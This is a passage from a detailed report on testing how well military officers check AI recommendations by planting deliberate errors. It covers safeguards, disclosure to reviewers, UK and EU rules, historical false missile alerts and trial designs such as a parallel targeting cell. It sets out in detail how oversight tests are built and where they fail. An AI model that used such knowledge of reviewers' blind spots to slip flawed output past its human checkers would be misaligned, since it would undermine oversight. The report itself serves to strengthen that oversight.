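standard deviations. The planning cell in the earlier example had a *d*′ of 2.3, a catch rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If a miss became five times as costly, the threshold would fall by 0.7 standard deviations.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 75% | 91% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 17% |
| Sound recommendations rejected per week | 19 | 66 |
| Real errors that pass per week | 1.3 | 0.5 |

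The commander would see the catch rate rise by 16 points, although the officers had become no better at telling flawed recommendations from sound ones. Each week, the cell would stop about one more real error but reject 47 more sound recommendations.

If officers are also scored on planted recommendations that are sound, they gain nothing by rejecting too much, but confirming that a recommendation is sound takes almost as much work as writing an error. Officers may also need a third option besides approving and rejecting. In Lain and colleagues' study, employees could report a doubtful email with one click, and the company sorted the reports with software and staff without much extra work. In a headquarters, a similar button could send a doubtful convoy recommendation to a second officer while planning continued. But if officers sent on half of their work, the second officer would have the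 same problem checking it.

### Mistaking a real error for a test

The most dangerous adaptation is to notice a real error and assume it was planted. On 11 September 2001, an air traffic controller phoned a US air defence centre to report that hijackers had taken a plane. The first response was "Is this real-world or exercise?", because the centre was about to take part in a large exercise. The question did little harm because the controller answered it immediately, and the 9/11 Commission concluded that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response because extra staff were on duty. A reviewer who sees a strange recommendation on a screen has nobody to ask whether the error is real.

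The suspicion would often be correct. In the planning cell, where about 1.4% of ordinary recommendations are flawed, planted errors make up 7% of all flawed recommendations if the tester plants them at a rate of 0.1%, 60% at a rate of 2%, and 89% at a rate of 10%. The share can be high even at a low planting rate if the tester concentrates on rare disasters. Suppose the software mistakenly recommends sending a convoy into a forbidden area once in 10,000 recommendations, and the tester plants that error once in 1,000. Ten of every eleven such recommendations an officer sees will then be tests.

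An officer who believes an error is planted will still stop it if they want a good score. But an officer who is busy, doesn't care about the score, and knows that headquarters blocks planted errors before they become orders may approve it, which is dangerous if the error is real. Approving a suspected test seems harmless and saves writing a report. An officer may also stop the convoy but not report the fault, so that if it is real, the software repeats it the next day.

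There seem to be no figures on how often this happens. Access logs can identify possible cases, such as an officer who opened the report of a destroyed bridge and approved the route anyway. But the officer may have misread the report, so someone has to ask what happened. Officers will probably answer more honestly if they won't be punished for admitting that they suspected a test.

The best protection is a procedure in which officers gain nothing by guessing which errors are planted. As at airports, the software could reveal a planted error only after the officer has stopped the recommendation and named the problem. If the software reveals nothing, the officer reports the fault as real. Approving a flawed recommendation counts as a miss even if the officer correctly guessed that it was a test. This procedure takes extra time because officers must write up errors that they are almost sure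 are planted.

The Houston laboratory gave analysts gift cards for spotting fake cases. This is an inexpensive way to learn what reveals that a case is planted, but it is riskier in a headquarters because it encourages people to ask whether a case is fake when they should be asking what is wrong with it. The tester could instead have officers guess which cases were fake after they finish the work, or get guesses from a separate panel of officers who have no recommendations to approve.

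Someone with the list of planted errors must also be available whenever officers are working. In August 2018 the US Democratic National Committee told the FBI that hackers were using a fake login page to try to break into its voter database. Within about a day it learned that the page was part of a security test, which people working for the party in Michigan had arranged without telling it. In a headquarters, a false alarm like that could stop every convoy until someone established that the software was sound. A duty officer with the list could settle the matter in a minute, but should do so only after the approver has stopped the recommendation. Otherwise officers would soon phone about every doubtful case instead of checking it.

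Even a good procedure may not stop officers from assuming that an error is a test if that kind of error almost never occurs in real work, such as a recommendation to strike a hospital. If an officer sees five in a year and all five are tests, the sixth will look like a test too. The headquarters can plant such errors only in the simulator, where everyone knows that nothing is real. It then can't measure how officers respond to them on an ordinary day, but it avoids teaching officers that a hospital on the target list is probably a test.

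## Preventing harm, informing reviewers and using the results

When an officer approves a planted error, the headquarters has to stop the bad order it wrote, explain it to the officer and remove its traces. Airports, Houston's forensic laboratory and the proposal for reliance drills each provide methods for part of this, which a headquarters can combine into seven safeguards.

### The safeguards in order

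1. Name an owner outside the tested unit. The owner decides what to plant and when, and answers for any harm. Someone inside the planning cell might be tempted to plant easy errors, and so might a contractor. Hunter and colleagues expect smaller organisations to hire specialists, as they do for phishing tests, and note that insurers typically charge less where risk management is strong. A contractor whose client wants a cheaper policy has a reason to produce good scores.

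2. Keep a sealed register. Before releasing an error, the owner records its identifier, the original recommendation, the change, the evidence that exposes it and the time by which it must be gone. The tested officers can't open the register, and the owner shouldn't be able to rewrite it after a disappointing result. One way to ensure this is to give an inspector a hash of each entry on the day it is made. (A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the file.)

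3. Put a technical block between approval and order. The system compares every outgoing order with the register and holds any that match. If it can't reach the register, it holds everything until the duty officer has confirmed by phone which orders are real.

4. Tell the officer immediately after the decision, as airport software does, whether they caught the error or missed it. If several desks handle the recommendation, the owner waits until the last one has decided.

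5. Review the original recommendation from scratch. It was sound when the tester copied it, but a road may have closed since.

6. Let any officer on duty suspend the test at once and explain later. Suspension withdraws every planted error still waiting for a decision and tells the officers which ones they were. Hunter and colleagues think testers should be less confident of preventing harm when time is short, when decisions are open-ended or irreversible, and when there are few fail-safes. Any of these is a good reason to suspend. But officers probably miss more errors when they are busy, so the owner should report how many working hours the test left out.

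7. Remove the planted material from working records and from the AI's training data. If developers retrain the AI on approved recommendations, a missed planted error becomes an example of good advice. A caught one is misleading too, because the AI never made that mistake. The AI may also consult old plans when it writes new ones, so the planted version has to leave that archive as well.

The register holds the only remaining copy, and staff label the officers' decisions on planted errors as tests. If the 45 planted errors that officers caught in the planning cell were counted as ordinary rejections, the recorded rejection rate would rise from 6.0% to 7.3%. The ICO already expects organisations to have documented controls that prevent human review from introducing errors into an AI system's later decisions.

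### One planted error, and a block that fails

Suppose a headquarters tests its supply officers in peacetime with the outdated fuel figure from the earlier worked example. With this planted error, the AI recommends sending a base four tankers on Thursday instead of the six it needs.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 15:00 | The owner, a major at another headquarters, enters both versions in the register |
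| Tuesday, 10:00 | The software shows an officer the four-tanker version |
| 10:20 | The officer approves it, and the block holds the order and notifies the owner |
| 10:21 | The officer's screen reveals the test and shows today's fuel report |
| 10:30 | A second officer reviews the six-tanker original and approves it |
| 11:00 | The owner confirms that the depot has received only the order for six |
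| 16:00 | Staff remove the four-tanker version from the planning records and the training data |

Suppose that at 10:20 the order system gives the approved recommendation a new number. The block finds no match, so the order for four tankers reaches the depot. The owner is expecting a message that the block has held the order. When none has arrived by 10:25, the owner phones the depot, cancels the order and has the duty officer alert everyone who received it. Staff then check the fuel forecast, the vehicle schedule and the base's own plans for the false figure. The owner suspends all planting until engineers have repaired the block and tested it with a harmless dummy order. The officer's miss still counts in the score, but the owner is responsible for the false order.

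A second barrier would make such an escape much rarer. The planning cell misses about two of its eight planted errors a week, or 104 a year. If the block failed once in 1,000 times, a false order would escape about once in ten years. Adding a barrier that failed once in 100 times would lengthen that interval to almost 1,000 years, provided the two failed for unrelated reasons. Two checks against the same register might fail together, since a wrong identifier would defeat both. A sergeant at the depot instructed to refuse any four-tanker order for that base is a better second barrier, because the sergeant doesn't need the identifier.

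### What to tell the officers

| What officers know | What the test measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary checking | Officers may feel betrayed when they find out |
| That planting occurs, but not when | Checking by people who know a test is possible | Some may take real errors for tests |
| The time of each test | Whether they can find errors when they look | It doesn't show whether they normally look |

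If the software reveals each planted error right after the decision, officers can be kept unaware of the test only until the first one. Keeping the test secret for longer would mean giving up immediate disclosure. Duolingo could leave its proctors uninformed because it used exam sessions that were already settled, so nobody had to correct a live decision.

Announcing each test is the most open approach, but it reveals the least about how reviewers ordinarily work. A general warning interferes less. Radiologists who had agreed to read mammograms hidden in their routine work still missed far more cancers there than in a declared test session. Evidently, reviewers who know only that tests will happen still miss enough errors to measure.

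For most organisations, the general warning is the best of the three. It should cover who runs the tests, what the owner records, who sees the scores and how to suspend a test. Consent is a weaker protection in a headquarters than in a hospital study, because an officer can hardly refuse. A senior commander should therefore authorise the programme, and someone with no stake in the results, such as an ethics committee, should review it first.

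### The "hypocrite commits" affair

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches (proposed code changes) to the maintainers who review and approve changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The researchers used false names and had nobody's permission. They wanted to show that an attacker could hide a security hole in an apparent bug fix. They called such a patch a "hypocrite commit".

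The University of Minnesota researchers sent five patches from two invented accounts, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. One was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account, and another was valid because the researchers had made a mistake in writing the bug. Maintainers did not accept the other three, though not always because they had noticed the flaw. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later confirmed that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of the kernel.

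Most of the harm came eight months later. In April 2021 the university sent some new patches of poor quality, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, mistook them for another experiment. He banned the entire university from contributing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. The Board judged that the new patches were honest work, but developers no longer trusted the university's earlier patches either. HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* counts nearly 400 of these since 2018, or about 80 for each patch sent under a false name. Readers' comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) mention 85 developers who helped to review them again. This second review found some faulty patches, which the developers corrected.

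The researchers withdrew their paper and apologised. Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List* quotes their letter, which said they had wanted to make Linux more secure and hadn't asked permission because the maintainers would then have been looking out for the patches. One LWN reader defended them, arguing that a real attacker could have sent the same patches and never admitted it. The reader's employer sends staff fake phishing emails without asking them, which the reader found annoying but hardly comparable to a medical experiment.

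Others replied that somebody senior authorises a workplace phishing test, and that employees accept such monitoring as a condition of the job. The maintainers had not agreed to any monitoring. One of the researchers who complained to the conference due to publish the paper argued that wasting people's time is itself a harm. One reviewer had tried to mentor the invented contributor.

The critics have the better case, because the researchers could have privately asked the project's leaders for permission without warning every maintainer. The leaders could then have blocked the patches and told the reviewers afterwards, and the reviewers would have been just as unprepared.

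A headquarters has the authority that the researchers lacked, but its tests can damage trust in the same way. If a tester forges an engineers' report to support a planted error, officers may start to doubt the engineers' genuine reports, much as Kroah-Hartman doubted honest patches. The tester should alter only the AI's recommendation, not the documents officers check it against.

### What UK and EU rules ask

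Neither the British guidance nor the EU's AI Act requires anyone to plant errors. The ICO's audit toolkit comes closest, but it lists "mystery shopping exercises" among its "options to consider" rather than its expectations. It describes these as exercises "where deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI".

Read literally, this is a different test from planting a flawed recommendation. The reviewer has already objected, and the misleading information tests whether they stand by the objection. A headquarters could run this test by having the software falsely confirm a fuel figure that an officer has questioned. The result would be useful, but it wouldn't show how often officers question wrong figures.

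Under the toolkit, organisations should log every time a reviewer overrides the AI and why, and give reviewers training, enough independence and a manageable caseload. They should also be able to re-review or overturn decisions, for instance those made by a "rogue" reviewer.

The ICO's newer guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), doesn't mention mystery shopping in its chapter on human involvement. The chapter requires involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the decision before it takes effect. Spot-checking decisions isn't enough, because the unchecked ones have no human involvement. Planting errors is compatible with this rule, since it tests the reviewers, not the decisions. But a high catch rate doesn't allow an employer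 to leave some decisions unreviewed.

This guidance was still a draft in late 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's role and powers on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The draft covers significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire someone or pay a benefit, so it wouldn't apply to choosing a convoy route. Separate provisions cover law enforcement and the intelligence services, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

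Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers remember that people may trust the output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to stop the system, but the article doesn't require anyone to measure how often they catch wrong outputs.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, doubts that a duty to make people aware of a bias is easy to enforce. It criticises the Act for concentrating on providers, when a system's design and the conditions in which people use it also cause automation bias. The experiments support this criticism, as Skitka's students missed just as many events after an explanation of automation bias as without one.

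The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The deadline for systems that public authorities already use is 2 August 2030.

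Most military headquarters will never come under Article 14, because the Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). If a haulage company and an army use the same planning software, the exclusion covers only the army's use. A headquarters can adopt the civilian rules voluntarily, but no EU regulator will check whether it has.

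### Penalties or changes to the work

The case for holding individuals responsible is that some officers don't check, although it is their duty. Consequences may also get their attention, as the email warnings in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* seem to have done.

But catch rates are a poor basis for punishment. Suppose the planning cell's four officers are equally good, each with a true catch rate of 75%. With 15 planted errors each, chance alone would separate the best and worst scores by about 23 percentage points on average, so a commander who disciplined the lowest scorer would be punishing bad luck. Officers who fear a miss may also reject sound recommendations more often, or cheat, as the missile officers in Montana did.

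Reviewers can also face pressure to approve the AI's recommendations. In 2019 the ICO said reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the AI, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). If a commander blames officers both for every convoy they delay and for every planted error they approve, the officers risk blame whatever they decide.

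Discipline is easier to justify when it is based on conduct. If access logs show that an officer repeatedly approved convoys without opening the required fuel report, despite having enough time to open it, the commander can act without a catch rate. The owner can therefore give each officer their own results in private and send the commander only the cell's totals.

Those totals can reveal problems that individual scores can't. The cell's 60 planted errors are too few to rank its four officers, but they can be enough to show that the workload is too high. Suppose the tester assigned the errors at random, half to quiet hours and half to busy ones, and the officers caught 28 of 30 in quiet hours and 17 of 30 in busy ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 times.

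The commander could then add an officer at the busiest times, postpone routine convoys or shorten the form for rejecting a recommendation. Each change has drawbacks, and the headquarters can find out whether the benefit justifies them by repeating the test with new errors of the same difficulty. If the officers now catch most of the errors in busy hours too, retraining them would have been the wrong remedy. If they still miss many, the headquarters can next examine how the software displays the evidence and whether the officers know how to use it.

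## Whether errors can be planted in live military command

A register, a block and a duty officer can contain a false fuel order, but a false warning of attack is much harder to contain. In 1979, 1980 and 2018, test material got into live warning systems, and people began to respond to attacks that weren't happening.

### The false attack of November 1979

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) is a joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on the continent. On 9 November 1979, its live warning display showed a test scenario of a mass Soviet missile attack as if it were real. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, explained the incident to President Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a set of White House papers by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and the system automatically sent the warning to command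 centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Meanwhile, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US nuclear bombers, noticed within a minute that something was wrong. They received data directly from satellites and radars as well as from NORAD. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars had detected none.

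Brown told Carter that officials had conclusively dismissed the warning in less than six minutes and that no nuclear forces had gone on alert. According to a later National Security Archive headline, however, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote in a memoir that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had told him of being a minute away from phoning the president.

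Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The Archive calls this a distortion, because software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow got into the live display. NORAD's commander, General Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators had not been able to reproduce the exact failure in four months, and that it could have been a human error, a computer error or both.

Brown banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without first warning everyone concerned. NORAD then moved its software testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US government's auditors.

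### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD checked its communication lines by constantly sending the other command centres messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. SAC's screens showed two missiles and soon 200. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that in less than two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

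NORAD's own screens showed nothing unusual, because they received their data by another route. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that NORAD's staff had no way of seeing what they were sending to everyone else. Officers soon suspected an error because the sensors had detected nothing and the numbers differed between command centres. Even so, it took 32 minutes to close the emergency conference.

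Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings went out again, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD had changed the software to catch a repeat of the error, but the change didn't work.

NORAD then switched to a line-check message that didn't resemble an attack warning, and installed a display of everything it sent out. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. These changes removed one cause of false alerts, but the GAO testified in 1985 that false events at NORAD had not stopped.

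### The Hawaii drill of January 2018

Shortly after 8 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency phoned the agency's warning centre, pretended to be the US military's Pacific Command and played a recorded missile warning. The recording began with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included "this is not a drill", a sentence from the script for a real alert, according to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

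In *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, Hawaii's investigator, Oliveira (2018), writes that one employee reported hearing only "this is not a drill", though everyone else in the room had clearly heard "exercise". The employee chose "missile alert" instead of "test missile alert" from a menu and clicked "yes" to confirm. Phones across the state then warned of an incoming missile.

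The agency knew within about a minute that the alert was false, but took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. It had no correction message ready, and it mistakenly believed it had to consult a federal agency first. The centre had already run the same checklist 26 times without an accident, but that record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because it is compatible with a true failure rate as high as one in nine.

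Hawaii suspended its drills and required two people to activate tests and real alerts, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). Oliveira recommended a separate practice computer and a confirmation message that names the action about to happen. The FCC advised emergency workers to stop saying "this is not a drill" in drills, according to WLRN's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018). In *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018), McGinnis, an FCC official, also called for software that separates live and test environments.

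These incidents were accidents, whereas a planned test has an owner who knows which item is false. That knowledge didn't help much in Hawaii, where the supervisor knew the warning was false and was on the phone to the warning centre when the drill began, but had no quick way to tell everyone who had received the alert.

### The case for testing commanders

Commanders still have good reason to find out how carefully their officers check AI output. According to a September 2026 CNN story cited in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran because of an "entirely false" intelligence report. An analyst using AI had misidentified the ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's sources said military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the mistake. One source believed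 the mistake had almost started a war.

Keating also describes the bombing of an elementary school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war. The bombing killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Palantir's command software, the Maven Smart System, helped US forces strike 1,000 targets that day, according to Bloomberg. The table separates what journalists have reported from what is still unresolved.

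| Case | Reported | Not established |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | An analyst who used AI produced a false report, and the military prepared to act on it | How the analyst used the AI, and how someone found the error |
| Minab school | Outdated data was the likely cause of the strike | What part Maven played, and whether anyone who approved the strike could have seen newer data |
| Changes to Maven | Palantir made the software review its underlying intelligence again before recommending a target | Whether this would have prevented the strike |

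AI may not have caused the strike on the school, since planners working from an old paper list could make the same mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that "before AI, we always had bad intel officers". She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where its data came from.

A test with planted errors might not have revealed the problem at Minab either. If approvers had newer information and didn't open it, planting outdated records in an exercise could have exposed that habit. If nobody had updated the record anywhere, even a diligent approver could have missed the error, and the remedy would have been to check the data.

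The pace of the attack is also a reason to test. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 officers had shared the approvals around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. The real figure may have been very different, because planners can approve targets long before a war begins.

On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time even when these were demonstrably wrong. They want military academies to train officers to challenge the AI's conclusions habitually, which they call "cognitive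 red-teaming". Such training requires no false data in live systems, but it doesn't show whether officers challenge the AI in their daily work.

### What makes live command different

A planted error can spread before the reviewer decides what to do about it. Many headquarters share a map of friendly and enemy forces that updates on everyone's screen. If a tester adds a false enemy column to the map to test one officer, a brigade 50 kilometres away may see it too. The tester can reduce this risk by changing only the recommendation on that officer's screen, but the officer may still phone the brigade to ask about it.

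Other units may also act before they receive an order. On 3 June 1980 an airborne command post in the Pacific took off because officers elsewhere had convened an emergency conference. By then NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. A brigade that hears it may have to move could recall its patrols at once. Stopping an approved recommendation from becoming an order would not prevent this, because the brigade would act before anyone had approved the recommendation.

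There may be too little time to correct a mistake. In the earlier example of a false fuel order, the owner waited five minutes for a message from the block before phoning the depot. That delay is short enough for a convoy that leaves on Thursday, but SAC's crews had orders to start their engines in less than two minutes. Some actions can't be undone even if the correction arrives a moment later. A missile may already have hit its target, or an air defence unit may have given away its position by switching on its radar.

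Planted warnings could also weaken trust in real ones. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one. In *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, the FCC's head of public safety, Fowlkes (2018), called the Hawaii alert a cry of "wolf" that had damaged the credibility of warnings. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first, since staff at the command posts seemed confused even after they had recognised the June warnings as false.

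False warnings were common even without planted ones. Between January 1979 and June 1980, US commanders held 147 conferences to assess possible threats to North America, or about two a week. Only four led to a higher-level conference, and two of those resulted from test data or a corrupted line check. Planting one warning a quarter that was convincing enough to reach that level would have raised the number of higher-level conferences from four to ten, none of them caused by a real attack.

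An enemy could also exploit the test. A hacker who took over the software could use it to put convincing false recommendations on officers' screens. A hacker who could read the register would learn which errors officers tend to miss, and one who could write to it could add genuine orders, which the block would then hold back.

An enemy may notice the response to a planted error even if it hasn't broken into any system. After the 1979 incident, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and start their own, a US defence official could not assure them that this wouldn't happen.

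### Why marking gives the test away

Staff normally mark exercise messages so that no one mistakes them for real ones. They say "exercise" three times before and after a spoken message, as the supervisor did in Hawaii. Digital messages can carry the mark in a separate field. The Common Alerting Protocol, the format behind US public alerts, has a status field that distinguishes actual alerts from exercises and tests. Link 16, a data link that NATO forces use to share radar tracks, has fields for marking a track as simulated or as part of an exercise. A display can then label or hide the track.

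Marking a planted error "exercise" is useful only if everyone who might act on the message can see the mark, including the officer being tested. An officer who sees the mark on one convoy recommendation out of 50 knows which one to check. The software could hide the mark from that officer and show it to everyone else, but the mark would be lost if the officer read the recommendation out over the phone or copied it into an email.

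A tester can avoid this problem by marking everything the officer sees. If an officer spends a whole shift on recorded or copied data, every item can carry the same label, whether it is sound or flawed. The label protects other units without revealing where the errors are. However, the officer will know from the label that no orders will go out, which may change how carefully they check.

### Training environments and ordinary work

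Hunter and colleagues would confine reliance drills for command and control operators to a training environment. These operators watch for hostile activity and respond to it, combining satellite data, intelligence reports and ground surveillance with the help of an AI that warns of threats. They should catch the AI's errors by comparing its conclusions with the other data. Hunter and colleagues suggest making drills more realistic by running them for a long time, so that operators have to stay vigilant as they would in real work.

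The case against this rule is that only live work shows how people ordinarily behave. The radiologists who read hidden mammograms, for example, missed far more cancers in routine work than in a declared test. Officers can get bored and tired in a long drill, but they still know it is a drill.

Hunter and colleagues don't extend this rule to all military work, because they generally let the risk of harm determine whether errors are planted in live work or in training. That risk is high when an officer decides whether to fire on an aircraft, because time is short and the decision is irreversible. A peacetime order for spare parts that nobody will need for two weeks is neither urgent nor irreversible. In wartime the distinction is less reliable, because a routine supply request can become urgent within an hour.

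### Four possible designs

A headquarters can plant errors in old data, in a copy of live data, in live paperwork or in live decisions to use force. The times in the table come from the examples below it and from the planning cell that plants eight errors a week.

| Design | Realism | Possible harm | Time to plant 60 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded operations | Moderate | Very low | Six afternoons |
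| Parallel cell on copied data | High, but with less at stake | Low | Five weeks |
| Live planting in reversible staff products | Very high | Low to moderate | 7.5 weeks |
| Live planting in engagement decisions | Very high | Catastrophic | 600 days |

**Replay of recorded operations.** Officers review recommendations from a past operation, some of which the tester has altered. An officer might review 40 in an afternoon, ten of them flawed, and errors that frequent will probably make the officer unusually alert. Officers may also remember what happened, and they can't phone a unit to confirm where it was at the time. Duolingo could slip old exam sessions into its normal queue, but a convoy from last March would not match today's map, so the replay has to be an open test, which officers know they are taking.

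A parallel cell is a second team that receives a copy of the live data and reviews the same recommendations at the same pace, but its approvals are not sent out as orders. The tester plants errors only in the copy. The main costs are extra staff and equipment. A headquarters could make the test more realistic by not telling either team which one is live. But both teams would then need a route for sending real orders, and a faulty switch between them could send out an order based on a planted error.

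**Live planting in reversible staff products.** The tester plants errors in work that nobody will act on for days, such as peacetime fuel plans and orders for spare parts. Officers believe the work is real because nearly all of it is. A product is reversible only if the tester can remove the error before anyone outside the desk can see it. An intelligence report may not qualify, even if it looks like paperwork that can be corrected later. In the case of the Chinese ship, military aircraft took off because of one.

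A tester could plant errors in live recommendations to use force. Suppose a commander reviews ten strike recommendations a day, and 1% of them are planted errors. It would take 600 days to reach 60 planted errors. If the commander approved 15 of those, and the block that stops approved errors from being carried out failed once in 1,000 times, there would be about a 1.5% chance that a planted error led to a real strike.

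A supporter could answer that real errors are a much greater danger than planted ones. If 1.4% of the ordinary recommendations were flawed and the commander also caught 75% of those, about 21 real errors would get through in the same 600 days. Even a small improvement in checking might then save more lives than the test put at risk. This argument would be strong if there were no other way to test the commander, but a replay or a parallel cell could reveal many of the same weaknesses without endangering anyone.

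Nobody could be sure of the 1.5% either, since NORAD's investigators could not reproduce the 1979 failure. Deliberately giving false information about a target to those who plan or decide on an attack is also hard to reconcile with the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires them to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

### A parallel targeting cell

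If a headquarters replaces its targeting staff every six months and the incoming officers arrive two weeks before they take over, evaluators can run a test during those two weeks.

1. A one-way link copies each target recommendation and its evidence to the incoming officers when the live cell receives it. The hardware can't send anything back.
2. Every item on the incoming officers' screens is labelled "copy".
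3. The evaluators add 24 flawed recommendations and 24 matched sound ones to the 1,200 ordinary ones. Each added item has a number that doesn't exist in the live system.
4. The incoming officers approve or stop each recommendation by the same deadline as the live cell, without seeing its decisions.
5. When they stop one, an evaluator looks it up in the register. If it isn't there, the evaluator phones the live cell and gives the number and the objection, and the live cell checks the target again.

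The phone call gives the incoming officers a reason to take the work seriously, because their objection may stop a real strike. The call is also fairly safe, because if an evaluator phoned about a planted error by mistake, the live cell would find no recommendation with that number. However, the incoming officers lose time they would otherwise spend sitting beside the people they are about to replace.

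Suppose they catch 17 of the 24 planted errors, or 71%, with a Wilson interval of 51% to 85%. They also stop 12 recommendations that later prove to contain real errors. The live cell stops 13 such recommendations, including nine of those 12.

The overlap gives an estimate of the live cell's catch rate, although nobody has planted errors in its work. The live cell caught nine of the 12 real errors that the incoming officers caught, or 75%, with an interval of 47% to 91%. The incoming officers caught nine of the 13 real errors that the live cell caught, or 69%, which is close to their 71% on planted errors. The planted errors were therefore probably about as hard to catch as the real ones, although the samples are small.

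The same figures give an estimate of the total number of real errors:

13 × 12 / 9 ≈ 17

Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Together the two cells found 13 + 12 − 9 = 16 different errors, so both missed about one. The number they both missed is probably higher, because the method assumes that the cells miss errors independently, and an error that is hard for one cell to find is likely to be hard for the other. If both rely on the same outdated record of a building, neither may notice that it has become a school. The headquarters therefore also needs someone to compare a sample of its target records with recent images.
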